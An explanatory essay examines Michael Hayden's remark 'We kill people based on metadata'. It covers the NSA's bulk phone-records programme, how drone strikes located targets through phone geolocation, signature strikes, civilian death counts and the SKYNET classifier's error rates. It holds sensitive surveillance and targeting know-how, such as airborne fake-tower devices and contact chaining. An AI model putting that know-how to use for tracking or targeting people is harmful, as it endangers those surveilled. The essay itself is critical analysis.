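# Michael Hayden's "We kill people based on metadata" and algorithmic targeting

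## What Hayden said and what he was arguing

Michael Hayden, a retired US Air Force general, said "We kill people based on metadata" on 1 April 2014, in a public debate on surveillance at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. He had directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and other electronic signals, from 1999 to 2005, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 2006 to 2009. The sentence has since been widely quoted in discussions of drone strikes and, more recently, of artificial intelligence in war. Far fewer people know that Hayden immediately denied that the government did this with the phone records he had come to discuss.

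Metadata is data about a communication, such as who called whom, when, for how long, and sometimes from where. Content is what the people said or wrote. A phone company's record of a forty-minute call to a suicide-prevention line at two in the morning is metadata, and the conversation itself is content. Anyone can guess what that call was about without a recording, so the distinction reassures some people much less than others.

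The phone records belonged to most of the American public. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect them in bulk. From 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Phone companies sent the NSA new records every day, showing both numbers and the date, time and length of each call. The public learned of this in June 2013 from classified documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked to journalists.

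### The exchange

Hundreds of students gathered in Shriver Hall that Tuesday night for "The Price of Privacy: Re-Evaluating the NSA", according to *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014), a report for the Johns Hopkins student newspaper. Major Garrett, CBS News's chief White House correspondent, moderated. Hayden's opponent was David Cole, a constitutional law professor at Georgetown University. Hayden told the audience that the two were "pretty good friends".

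Cole challenged the government's standard reassurance about surveillance. President Obama had told reporters in June 2013 that nobody was listening to Americans' calls and that the agencies were only sifting metadata. Cole quoted Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, who had said that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life" and that with enough of it "you don't really need content". According to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*, a post on a national security law site for which Cole wrote, Hayden's answer referred directly to Baker's words.

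ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* has the longest printed version of that answer. Hayden began by calling Baker's description "absolutely correct". He then said, "We kill people based on metadata", and immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." He asked the audience to consider how the NSA actually ran the programme rather than its "potentiality". He said the agency had been getting the records from the phone companies since October 2001 and kept them "in a lockbox" that it could open only "under very strict limitations", for instance to check a number connected to a terrorist.

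In the famous sentence, Hayden bluntly granted Cole's premise about the power of metadata. He then distinguished this programme, arguing that the premise settled nothing about it. His reference to phone companies and October 2001 leaves little doubt about what he meant by "this metadata". One technical detail favours his denial. Stone, a law professor who reviewed the programme for Obama, notes in his retrospective, *The NSA, the Metadata Program, and the FISC*, that the records included no geographical locations; so by themselves they could not have led a drone to a phone.

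### How the second sentence fell away

Jeffery printed both the statement and the denial that followed it on 3 April, but quoted the statement as "We kill people with metadata". Cole, ABC News and the site that posted the video clip all have "based on", so "with" is probably a reporter's slip. It changes the meaning somewhat, since "with" makes the data sound like the weapon rather than a ground for somebody's decision.

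The sentence began to spread widely five weeks later. On 10 May, Cole (2014) used it to open a case for the USA Freedom Act, a bill to end the bulk collection, in *‘We Kill People Based on Metadata’*, a post for the New York Review of Books. Cole recounted quoting Baker, wrote that Hayden had agreed and "raised him one", and quoted the sentence before turning to Congress. The post omits Hayden's denial, as does Just Security's *Michael Hayden*, a shorter piece of the same day in which Cole called the remark a "remarkable admission". Slashdot's *Former NSA Director*, an item on a technology forum, repeated the sentence and added that metadata is sometimes "the entire investigation", a claim Hayden had not made. ABC News included the denial in its opening line, but its headline carried only the first half of the remark.

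For the purpose of Cole's argument, the omission was hardly unfair, because he quoted the sentence as proof that metadata is revealing, and Hayden had conceded that. But Cole put it at the top of an article about Americans' phone records, where a reader could easily conclude that those records were used in the killing. Hayden had denied this immediately after the sentence Cole quoted.

### What a programme could do and what it does

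Hayden's position deserves serious consideration. Governments hold many powers that would be frightening without rules, and citizens ordinarily judge them by those rules and by how officials behave. Hayden could cite evidence on both. Only 22 people at the NSA could approve a search of the database, as PBS reported, and they had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the number was associated with terrorism. The review panel on which Stone sat found no evidence that the agency had knowingly broken the law. Stone, who had arrived deeply sceptical of the NSA, also reports a fair argument for keeping a programme that seldom turns anything up: people keep a fire alarm even though it may save a life only once in a decade. Hayden himself told the Johns Hopkins audience that openness reduces "operational efficiency", and that making them more comfortable would make them a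 little less safe.

Cole answered that privacy covers more than the content of calls. A person's calling records, taken together, show associations and interests in great detail, and a computer can search millions of records far more easily than anyone can listen to millions of conversations. The assurance that the government holds "only metadata" therefore makes the more practical form of mass surveillance sound like the milder one. He also thought the rules were loose, because the NSA did not have to justify its suspicion to a judge and its searches reached people up to three steps from a suspect. In his example, your aunt calls a pizza delivery man whom a suspected terrorist once called, and you end up in a database of suspected terrorist contacts. During the debate he also argued that foreigners have privacy rights too and that no system of checks works if the public does not know what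 officials are doing.

Hayden and Cole disagreed more about whether holding the data is itself a harm than about the facts. On that question, the President's Review Group, the five-member panel that included Stone, was closer to Cole. Its members warned in December 2013 that future officials might decide the database was "there for the plucking", even if their predecessors had behaved well.

The NSA had also broken the programme's privacy rules. In March 2009, the panel recounted, the surveillance court learned that for two and a half years the NSA had been checking all incoming records against an "alert list" of phone numbers, almost 90 per cent of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton found that the agency had "so frequently and systematically violated" the rules that this part of the system had never worked properly. He attributed the violations to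 misunderstanding, and until September 2009 he let the NSA search the records only with the court's approval, case by case. The violations happened after Hayden had left the agency, and the NSA persuaded the judge that it had fixed the faults, but they are still a problem for an argument that rests on how the programme "is actually conducted".

### Whether the NSA mapped social networks

Hayden made one claim specific enough to check, which was that the NSA could not use the records to "create your social network, your social interactions, your patterns of behavior". He said that doing so might be useful or might be illegal, but "it's not done".

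The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body, had published a detailed study of the programme in January 2014. The study described an ordinary search, in which an analyst entered an approved "seed" number and the software returned every number that had been in contact with it. The NSA called these numbers the first hop. The analyst could then look up their contacts, the second hop, and the contacts of those contacts, the third, and see the date, time and length of the calls. The NSA called this process contact chaining. The programme's purpose was to map social networks in this way.

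Hayden presumably meant the network of an ordinary listener with no tie to any suspect. Read that way, his claim has better support, because the NSA told the board that it began each search from a specific number or similar identifier and did not search the whole database for patterns.

But the board also described a second route, an automatic process that the court had approved in 2012. The database itself traced all approved seeds out to three hops and copied the results into a separate repository, the "corporate store". *Ancient History*, a post on the surveillance blog emptywheel, reproduces the board's explanation that analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that nobody suspected of anything. They could also apply other methods of analysis and combine the records with data from other programmes. The board saw no evidence that officials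 were misusing records to harass people or single them out. Still, for anyone within three hops of a seed, the rules allowed what Hayden said they forbade.

Six months before the debate, Risen and Poitras (2013), in *N.S.A. Gathers Data on Social Connections of U.S. Citizens*, reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had been graphing some Americans' social connections since November 2010, including their associates, their travelling companions and their whereabouts at certain times. Analysts could add bank codes, passenger lists, Facebook profiles and other material to the phone and email records. Mainway, a repository that was one of their main tools, took in 700 million phone records a day in 2011. NSA officials would not say which databases fed the graphs, but said that the domestic call records were not among them.

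If that is true, Hayden's denial still holds for one database, but it is much less reassuring, since an American in the audience would care whether the NSA could chart her friendships and probably not which database it used. The agency had asked for permission to analyse Americans' metadata in this way as early as 1999, the year he became its director, and was refused. The Bush administration agreed in 2008, and the practice went into general use two years later under an internal directive, without review by the surveillance court or public debate. For that data, officials turned potential into practice on their own authority and told nobody outside. This doesn't refute Hayden's distinction between the two, but it shows that the distinction depends on the rules staying in place.

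### 288 seeds and 6,000 numbers

In Jeffery's account, Hayden also said that the NSA had made only 288 queries of the "foreign metadata system", and that these had linked more than 6,000 US numbers to the seeds. That label is wrong, because the Review Group gives 288 as the number of identifiers that the NSA queried in 2012 alone in the domestic phone-records programme, the one with the lockbox. According to Benton's *NSA queried phone records of just 248 people despite massive data sweep*, the total rose to 423 in 2013, and the subjects of the searches included 248 known or presumed Americans.

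It is less clear what the 6,000 counts. It matches a figure from Stone, quoted in emptywheel's *Is NSA Wiretapping Now Rather Than Tipping?* (2014), for the numbers that the 2012 queries "touched". The post objects that Stone never defined the word. The definition matters because 6,000 numbers from 288 seeds is about 21 per seed, far fewer than estimates of how many numbers a search could reach. The Review Group assumed, for illustration, that a phone has contact with 100 others over five years, which gives 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. The oversight board assumed 75 new contacts for each number and calculated more than 420,000 numbers for one three-hop search, and over 120 million for a year's worth of seeds.

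These are estimates, and overlap between people's contacts would lower them. But 6,000 is smaller than even the first hop under either assumption. The most likely explanation is that it counts only numbers an analyst examined in some way, and leaves out the far larger set whose records the searches made available. Both counts are legitimate, but Hayden's favours the programme because it leaves out most of the exposure that worried Cole. According to the Review Group, only twelve tips reached the FBI in 2012.

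### What became of the programme

Six months after the debate, Hayden defended the collection again at Stanford University. According to *Former NSA director defends surveillance programs* (2014), a report from CISAC, the university's security research centre, he compared the records to billing statements and said, "There is no content. It is not electronic surveillance." He conceded that the programme was "theoretically frightening" but asked whether anyone had concrete evidence of harm. He had made the same appeal to practice in April, but his argument about content was different. It fits poorly with his earlier answer, because if Baker was "absolutely correct", the lack of content offers little protection.

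By then the programme had few defenders outside the agencies. The oversight board had concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it, and had found no case in which it made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Obama ordered the NSA to obtain a judge's approval for each seed number. On 2 June 2015 he signed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request them under a court order. Stone later noted press reports that the NSA had recommended dropping what remained. He was not surprised, given the expense and the lack of results, and he suspected that the agency would have given up sooner if Snowden's leak had not made that look like a defeat.

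The law dealt with records that the government compels companies to hand over. It did not stop agencies from buying data from brokers, who sell location histories and much other data from people's phones. At Stanford, Hayden had joked that the government was one of the least of his listeners' worries, because Google knew more about them. That is less comforting if the government can buy such data from the companies that hold it. The argument was still going in July 2026, when Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warned that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Hayden would probably reply, as he did to Cole, that being able to do something doesn't mean the government does it, but after the secret rule change of 2010, that reply needs some evidence.

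## How US drone strikes used phone data, and how far metadata decided them

Hayden denied only that the government used the American phone records to kill people. He did not withdraw the claim that it killed people based on other metadata, and he did not describe how. Readers have since taken his sentence to refer to two different practices. In one, an agency has already decided whom it wants to kill and uses his phone to find him. In the other, the signature strike, the agency does not know who the people are and attacks because their behaviour or location fits a pattern it links to militants. Metadata would have a much larger role in a signature strike, because it would have to help show that somebody is an enemy at all.

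Hayden does not seem to have said publicly which practice he meant. He came closest in a 2016 interview on the podcast *The Jordan Harbinger Show*, while promoting his memoir, *Playing to the Edge*. He recalled missions on which NSA language analysts listened to terrorism suspects. "We had geolocated the phone, we were intercepting the call live", he said. Just before the shot, somebody would ask the analyst to confirm that the voice belonged to the right man. Analysts who said yes would then hear the explosion, and some asked to be excused from the work. These missions targeted known individuals, though Hayden was not explaining his remark of two years earlier.

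### From a phone to a strike

The Intercept, a news site that worked from Snowden's documents, published much of the public detail about that hunt in a report on 10 February 2014, seven weeks before the debate. In May, ABC News connected the report with Hayden's remark. The report's main source was an anonymous former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the military command that hunts high-value terrorist suspects. The operator had also worked with the NSA.

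The hunt starts with a selector, an identifier such as the number of a phone or of its SIM card. Analysts link the selector to a suspect by working out what his voice sounds like and who his friends, commander and subordinates are. The operator said the resulting picture is "not always correct". If the president approves the man as a target, the authorisation lasts 60 days, after which officials have to review it.

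The security technologist Schneier explains in *Finding People's Locations Based on Their Activities in Cyberspace* that a mobile network always has to track which cell a phone is in to route calls to it. Comparing the phone's signal at several towers gives a closer position. For a strike, the military wants a more precise location, so a drone or other aircraft carries a device that imitates a tower and forces the phone to connect to it. This locates the phone to within 30 feet, about nine metres. JSOC's version was code-named GILGAMESH. The CIA had a similar system, SHENANIGANS, which also collected data from wireless routers and computers. On one six-month deployment, it flew 43 times and mapped the Wi-Fi networks of nearly every major town in Yemen.

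The military calls the sequence "find, fix, finish". In Yemen, according to the operator, the find was the lock on the phone, the fix came from the drone's camera, and the finish was the missile.

Even when all this works perfectly, a strike can kill the wrong person, because the device locates a phone and not the person carrying it. Some suspects didn't know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, wives or children. Taliban leaders who did know would put everyone's SIM cards in a bag at a meeting, mix them up and hand them out again, and some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones", the operator said, in the hope that the right man was holding them. Better geolocation doesn't solve this problem. A strike on a borrowed phone may kill a child, while a strike on a shuffled SIM card would probably kill another fighter.

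### What one operator could know

The operator estimated that "almost 90 percent" of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan began with signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. He could tell because the mission reports recorded what had triggered each operation.

This estimate is good evidence that phones were the usual way to find people in that war, but it cannot show that nine in ten strikes had no other basis. It covers one man's assignments in one country, and it includes raids, in which soldiers can see a man's face and take him prisoner. Signals intelligence includes the content of calls as well as metadata, and a trigger is only where an operation starts.

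The Intercept also cites Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator, in support of the operator's account. Bryant knew a great deal about what strikes did to people, but he said that crews had little idea where their intelligence came from, and of the NSA's involvement he said, "I have no clue". The Snowden documents are stronger corroboration. They confirm the airborne devices, and one credits geolocation with "untold numbers of enemy killed and captured in Afghanistan", but they do not give an error rate. The report therefore provides fairly good evidence of the method. Its evidence that mistakes happened is the word of somebody placed to see them, and it does not establish how common they were. Critics often quote the report's phrase "death by unreliable metadata", which is the reporters' summary of what the operator had come to believe.

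### Whether metadata was enough

Defenders of the strikes argue, reasonably, that metadata only locates a man whom other evidence has already marked as a target, and that nobody fires on a location alone. A spokeswoman for the National Security Council told The Intercept that "our assessments are not based on a single piece of information". Hayden's voice check fits this account, because it uses the sound of the call itself, and it would catch most borrowed phones. In the New York Times article *To keep America safe, embrace drone warfare*, Hayden (2016) wrote that the strikes of 2008 drew on human reports, surveillance technology and the drone's own camera. He also described an error that seems to have had little to do with phones. In late 2006 a strike killed a one-legged member of the Haqqani network, an ally of the Taliban, whom the CIA had mistaken for a one-legged commander in the same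 network.

The operator agreed that the rules required at least two sources of intelligence before a strike, but complained that both often came from the NSA. Where the sources come from matters more than how many there are, because two sources check each other only if they can go wrong separately. If analysts have tied a SIM card to the wrong man, a second intercept of the same card will seem to confirm the match, and so will video of somebody carrying the phone. An informant who knows the suspect by sight could expose the error, as could an analyst who knows the suspect's voice, if the person using the phone is talking.

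The US had informants and troops in Afghanistan, but the operator said JSOC had almost no human sources in Yemen, so all its strikes there relied on signals and imagery. He thought mistakes were even more likely in Pakistan. The spokeswoman would not say whether the government ever ordered strikes without human intelligence.

Metadata alone probably decided few of these strikes. But where the camera could confirm only that a man was there, the link between a name and a SIM card could determine who was killed, even under the rule requiring two sources. Hayden's phrase "based on metadata" is about right for those cases.

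The operator also said that getting from the first intelligence to a strike in Yemen could take 18 months or longer. He thought that commanders who finally had the target in view were more likely to fire, even with civilians nearby, because they might never get another chance.

### Strikes on people without names

Signature strikes are named for "certain signatures, or defining characteristics", according to Council on Foreign Relations material on Daniel Klaidman's book about Obama's drone war. Hayden played a large part in their history. According to press reports cited in emptywheel's *Which Came First, Unilateral Strikes or Signature Strikes?*, the Pakistani army chief approved them at a meeting with Hayden and the director of national intelligence on 9 January 2008. Hayden urged President Bush to step up the campaign that year. When Hayden and his deputy explained the practice to the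 new president in 2009, Obama reportedly snapped, "That's not good enough for me", but let it continue. Salon (2015) counts 52 strikes in 2009 and 128 in 2010.

Hayden's article is the fullest public defence of the campaign by anyone who ran it. He wrote that the intelligence behind signature strikes, which critics called indiscriminate, "always had multiple threads and deep history", and that the data was "near encyclopedic". The CIA had watched training camps where men leapt off motorbikes and fired at simulated targets. Many of the strikes killed important people whose presence the agency had suspected, and Hayden made no apology for killing the lower ranks, because armies in war kill foot soldiers. He also quoted letters, captured by US forces in Osama bin Laden's house, in which bin Laden's lieutenants complained of their losses and asked whether to stop operations and hide. The letters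 are good evidence that the campaign hurt al-Qaeda, but much weaker evidence of who else it killed.

Micah Zenko, who had studied the strikes for ten years, replied within a day in *Evaluating Michael Hayden's Defense of CIA Drone Strikes*. He cited classified reports, obtained by NBC News, that classed a quarter of the people killed in Pakistan between September 2010 and October 2011 as "other militants", a label that does not suggest detailed knowledge of who they were. The government had knowingly targeted only one of eight US citizens who had died in drone strikes. Cortright, a peace researcher at Notre Dame, added a reporter's finding from intelligence documents that only six of 482 people killed in Pakistan in the year to September 2011 were top al-Qaeda leaders. Hayden could answer that last figure because he had openly defended killing foot soldiers, but he had no answer to the "other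 militants" figure, although those strikes happened after he left.

Outsiders cannot settle the argument because the CIA has not released its files. The Intercept's *The Absurd Timing of Michael Hayden’s Drone Campaign* points out that two days before Hayden's article appeared online, a CIA lawyer told a court that even the dates and places of strikes had to stay secret. A reviewer of Hayden's memoir in The New York Review of Books, who had interviewed him, found him "generally too shrewd to say things that are outright false" but prone to omissions and half-truths. The claim of "multiple threads" could be true even if the threads were not independent.

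Hayden's article opens with a conversation between a commander and an analyst that he calls representative of many missions. They use informants, video and intercepts to identify two al-Qaeda men in a guesthouse, and choose a bomb. The commander then asks about a small building nearby that may be empty. If "military-age males" come out after the explosion, he says, "Kill them." So even a strike on known men could include an order to kill others based on their apparent age, sex and location, without any phone data. The public evidence on signature strikes also mostly concerns how people looked from above. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, give the example of young men doing jumping jacks at an apparent training camp. Phone records may well have been among Hayden's threads of intelligence, but his sentence about metadata fits the tracking of named men better than the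 signature strikes that people often use it to describe.

### The compound in January 2015

One strike on unidentified people is unusually well documented because it killed two Western hostages. Al-Qaeda had held Warren Weinstein, an American aid worker, since 2011 and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian, since 2012. A drone fired on the compound in Pakistan's tribal areas where they were being held. An official told ABC News that the strike took place on 14 January 2015. The Washington Post's *Obama apologizes for attack that killed two hostages* (2015) reported that the CIA carried out the strike and had given assurances that only al-Qaeda fighters were there.

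The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American who was an al-Qaeda leader. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* acknowledged that the government had not specifically targeted Farouq or known he was there. The same was true of Adam Gadahn, another American member, who died that month, probably in a separate strike. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015), a reporter asked whether the United States had hit a place that "al Qaeda guys went" without having particular individuals in mind. Earnest said yes, and explained that officials had reached "near certainty" that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that no civilians would be harmed. Officials were right about the leaders, but the strike did harm civilians.

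Officials had hundreds of hours of surveillance, almost continuous in the final days before the strike. The World's *Obama admits accidentally killing 3 Americans in counterterrorism strikes in Pakistan* (2016) notes that the White House said it also had other intelligence but would not confirm a human source on the ground. In a Washington Times column (2015), Hayden argued that "they did everything right" and that demanding more would amount to telling them not to act. He mentioned in passing that the number of bodies had surprised them.

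Watching a compound for longer improves the estimate of who comes and goes, but it does little to reveal a prisoner whom the guards keep indoors and who presumably has no phone. A few hundred more hours might only have made officials more confident. Hayden is right that perfect intelligence is an impossible standard, but the hours of surveillance could not support the second near certainty as well as the first.

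A news report preserved in News Sniffer's *White House admits* concluded that signature strikes had continued despite a 2013 rule requiring near certainty that "the terrorist target is present". By the usual definition, the strike was a signature strike because nobody knew whom the missile would kill, though the government could answer that it had identified the place and the organisation, and that a leader was in fact inside.

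### Counting the dead

Zenko averaged three monitoring organisations' counts and estimated that Hayden authorised 48 strikes as CIA director, which killed 532 people, 144 of them (27 per cent) civilians. Hayden had written that claims of a high civilian share were "totally at odds with the intelligence I have reviewed", but he gave no number of his own.

In July 2016 the US government published its first totals for strikes and deaths, covering January 2009, when Obama took office, to the end of 2015. *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports 473 strikes that killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. By these figures, about 2 to 5 per cent of the dead were civilians. Outside organisations' estimates for the same years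 ranged from just over 200 civilian deaths to just over 900, so even the lowest was well above the government's maximum.

Some of the difference between Zenko's figures and the government's is real, because they cover different years and probably different countries. ODNI left out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) says the total likely included Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Even the highest outside estimate, divided by the government's 473 strikes, comes to about two civilian deaths per strike, compared with three under Hayden, so strikes probably did become less deadly to civilians.

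The rest of the difference comes from the evidence used and from who counts as a civilian. The monitors work mainly from press reports, with some field research, and ODNI warns that militants plant false stories in the local press. The government has video, intercepts and informants that the monitors don't have access to. ODNI also says that it did not treat every man of military age as a combatant, and that it counted people as non-combatants when it had too little evidence to decide. These are fair points, but the government classifies the dead partly with the same kinds of intelligence it used to select them. If it wrongly tied a SIM card to a militant, that mistake could lead to a strike and then help to get the victim counted as a combatant. Outsiders cannot check, because the government released only totals. Purkiss, of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, had the same problem with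 the figures for 2016, when the government reported one civilian death in 53 strikes and the Bureau reported four to six in 49.

Raman and colleagues used the Bureau's data on Pakistan to look for the effect of Obama's stricter standard. They found that civilian deaths fell sharply, by about 12 a month, or two per strike, roughly two years before Obama announced the policy in May 2013. Officials told them in interviews that they had begun to apply the standard around the time of the fall. Other things were changing in the Pakistan campaign at the time, so the policy may not explain the whole fall, but the result supports Hayden's general view that the rules for using a power matter as much as the power.

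### The rules in 2026

The Bush administration, under which Hayden ran most of his strikes, asked for "reasonable certainty" and accepted some civilian deaths. Raman and colleagues list four tests in Obama's policy for strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a "continuing imminent threat to U.S. persons", capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain of the target's identity and nearly certain that no civilians would die. Applied strictly, the identity test would have ended signature strikes, but the compound in Pakistan shows that officials applied it more loosely.

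These rules were presidential instructions rather than law, so later presidents could change them. Donald Trump loosened them in 2017, Joe Biden restored much of Obama's standard in 2022, and Trump relaxed them again early in 2025. His administration's counterterrorism strategy lists "foreign narcoterrorists" and "violent left-wing extremists" as threats alongside jihadists. Black Agenda Report's *DOCUMENT* (2026) reprinted the strategy in July under the heading "We Will Find You and We Will Kill You". The administration does not appear to have published the operating rules, including how certain a commander must now be of a target's identity before a strike.

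## Whether an NSA algorithm chose people to kill

In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup linked Hayden's sentence to SKYNET, an NSA experiment that applied machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to Pakistani phone metadata. Their Ars Technica UK article, headlined "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people", opened with his words. The University of Milan's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) reproduces the opening, in which Grothoff and Porup claim that Snowden's documents suggest "many of those people may have been innocent".

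Readers took this further. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, quotes a tweet saying that the government was using "a poorly trained spam filter to automatically assassinate people". The World Socialist Web Site (2016) attributed an "unknown portion" of drone strikes to programmes like SKYNET. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* noted that the US had classed most of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004 as extremists, and added that they "may in fact have been innocent". The leaked slides discuss the software's mistakes at some length but do not mention any deaths.

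### The experiment

In the NSA's *SKYNET*, a presentation dated 5 June 2012, analysts asked whether they could use a handful of al-Qaeda couriers' selectors to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They scanned every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all, instead of tracing calls outward from a known number as the NSA did with the American records.

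The software measured 80 features of each selector's travel, contacts and daily routine. The couriers, who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, used more cell towers than typical Pakistanis, which meant they travelled more. The NSA's second *SKYNET* presentation (2015), which The Intercept published with the first, lists other behaviour that analysts thought suspicious, such as receiving calls without making any, swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off. A trader who visits Lahore every other week and has his customers call him, so that they pay for the calls, would match some of these patterns.

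The analysts had seven known courier selectors. They held out each one in turn, trained the software on the other six and on 100,000 random Pakistani selectors, and tested whether it could find the one they had held out. They assumed the random selectors belonged to innocent people. Their first method, which averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average, did badly, so they tried a random forest.

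A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which sorts selectors by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers. The software builds each tree from a different random part of the training data, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* explains that the software then averages the trees' predictions to give each selector a single score.

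Someone still has to set the threshold score for a match. The miss rate is the share of real couriers who score below it, and the false alarm rate is the share of everyone else who scores above it. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but misses more couriers. The analysts reported false alarm rates at the threshold where the software missed half of the couriers, and the random forest's rate was 0.18 per cent.

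To get more training data, they searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent. The table gives the results and the number of false alarms each rate would produce among 55 million selectors.

| Method | False alarm rate at 50% miss rate | False alarms among 55 million | Already monitored, top 100 | Already monitored, top 500 |
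|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.13 (expected) | 0.64 (expected) |
| Average of the couriers (all features) | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, added data | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6 | 21 |

These rates are less precise than they look because they are based on so few cases. With seven couriers, missing half means missing three or four. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for three misses out of seven runs from about 10 to 82 per cent, so the experiment is very weak evidence of how many couriers the software would miss in practice. The lower false alarm rate, 0.008 per cent of 100,000 test selectors, is eight selectors. The added data also made the model slightly worse on another of the analysts' measures, which is based on how near the top the model ranks a held-out courier.

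### From error rates to people

Even a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent may be too high if couriers are rare, and nobody outside the NSA knows how many there were. If there were 1,000 among the 55 million selectors, the better model would find 500 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 other people, so about one in ten of the people it flagged would be a courier. With only 100 couriers, it would be about one in ninety. The earlier model would raise 99,000 false alarms, so even with 1,000 couriers, only about one in 200 of the people it flagged would be a courier.

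Two days after the Ars Technica article, Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the better model would produce about 15,000 false alarms. He applied its false-alarm rate to Pakistan's whole population, which Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) puts at about 182 million. But the software scored phones, so it could not flag anyone without one. The lower figure of 4,400 is right for this experiment, although it counts selectors, and some people have several.

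The top of the ranking encouraged the analysts. The NSA was already monitoring, or had "tasked", six of the 100 highest-scoring selectors. A random 100 would include 0.13 tasked selectors on average, so the software did 46 times better than chance.

This is good evidence that the software picked out the kind of phone that interested the NSA, but much weaker evidence that the owners were militants. The Intercept (2015) found members of Pakistan's spy agency on the visible part of the list, and a selector described only as "Sikh Extremist". The chance figure also implies that the NSA was monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million selectors, which is far too many for monitoring to mean much about any one of them. The number of monitored selectors in the top 100 rose from one to six when the analysts added training examples from the NSA's own reports, but the six may include some of those examples.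 The agency was probably already monitoring some of those people, and nothing in the slides indicates that the analysts removed them before counting.

### Whether the test was sound

Grothoff and Porup's criticism of the method relied on one expert, Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which produces statistics on human rights abuses. Ball called the NSA's approach "ridiculously optimistic". His criticism is serious because software of this kind needs many examples of what it is looking for, and seven couriers are too few to show what couriers are generally like. The seven also worked for the same leaders, so the software may have learned the habits of one network. Ball was more measured when he told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the NSA had trained it on insufficient and unrepresentative data and had not validated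 it adequately.

His most quoted objection was that "if they are using the same records to train the model" as to test it, their assessment was "completely bullshit". He would be right in that case, because a model can memorise its training examples. Nextgov took this conditional objection as a description of what the NSA had done. But the slides clearly show that the analysts held out each courier before testing, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly reported. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the couriers, which removes much of the case against the miss rate, although the sample was still tiny.

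The objection may still hold for the false alarm rate. The slides do not make clear whether the 100,000 random selectors in the test were different from those in the training data. If they were the same, the software had already learned to classify those phones as innocent, and it would probably raise more false alarms among the other 55 million. Holding out one courier is also a weaker test if he travels the same routes as the other six, and the analysts found that the couriers' selectors mostly grouped together. The analysts had also chosen the extra examples partly for their travel patterns, so a courier who travelled like everyone else would not have been among them.

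Ball was therefore right that the validation was inadequate, though not for the reason most often repeated. Later accounts have also erred in the NSA's favour. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* says the agency was "ecstatic" when the software, given six of the couriers, identified the seventh. But at the threshold the analysts reported, the software missed half the couriers. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote only that the number of monitored selectors near the top of the ranking was "hopefully indicative" of how the software would perform outside the experiment.

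### Leads or targets

Robbins thought Ars Technica had misunderstood the software's purpose. According to Gerwitz's summary, he replied that sifting a large dataset for candidates is a normal use of such methods, that the candidates were leads for tracking an organisation, and that the NSA had not yet put the experiment into operation. The slides do not connect a high score to a kill list.

This is a strong argument, because a courier is usually more useful alive. The CIA found Osama bin Laden by following one, partly through his calling patterns. For finding couriers to follow, being right one time in ten would be an excellent result. If there were 1,000 couriers, an analyst picking phones at random would find one in every 55,000, so the software would improve the odds more than 5,000 times. Nine of every ten people it flagged would be innocent and would be watched needlessly, but an analyst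 could drop them after looking further.

The numbers and dates are also evidence against the headline. Popular Science cites 3,994 deaths from US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false alarms the earlier model would produce. It takes this as a sign that the government did not treat every match as a threat. The strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, two years before the analysts presented their preliminary results, so most of the people killed cannot have been chosen using this model.

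Robbins's argument is weaker on what happened next. The second presentation lists "courier machine learning models" among the analyses that SKYNET ran on bulk phone data, which suggests that the NSA at least intended to use them routinely. It also describes a "human in the loop" who was to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities. That makes automatic killing very unlikely, but it doesn't show what the analyst did with a promising selector. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that he expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

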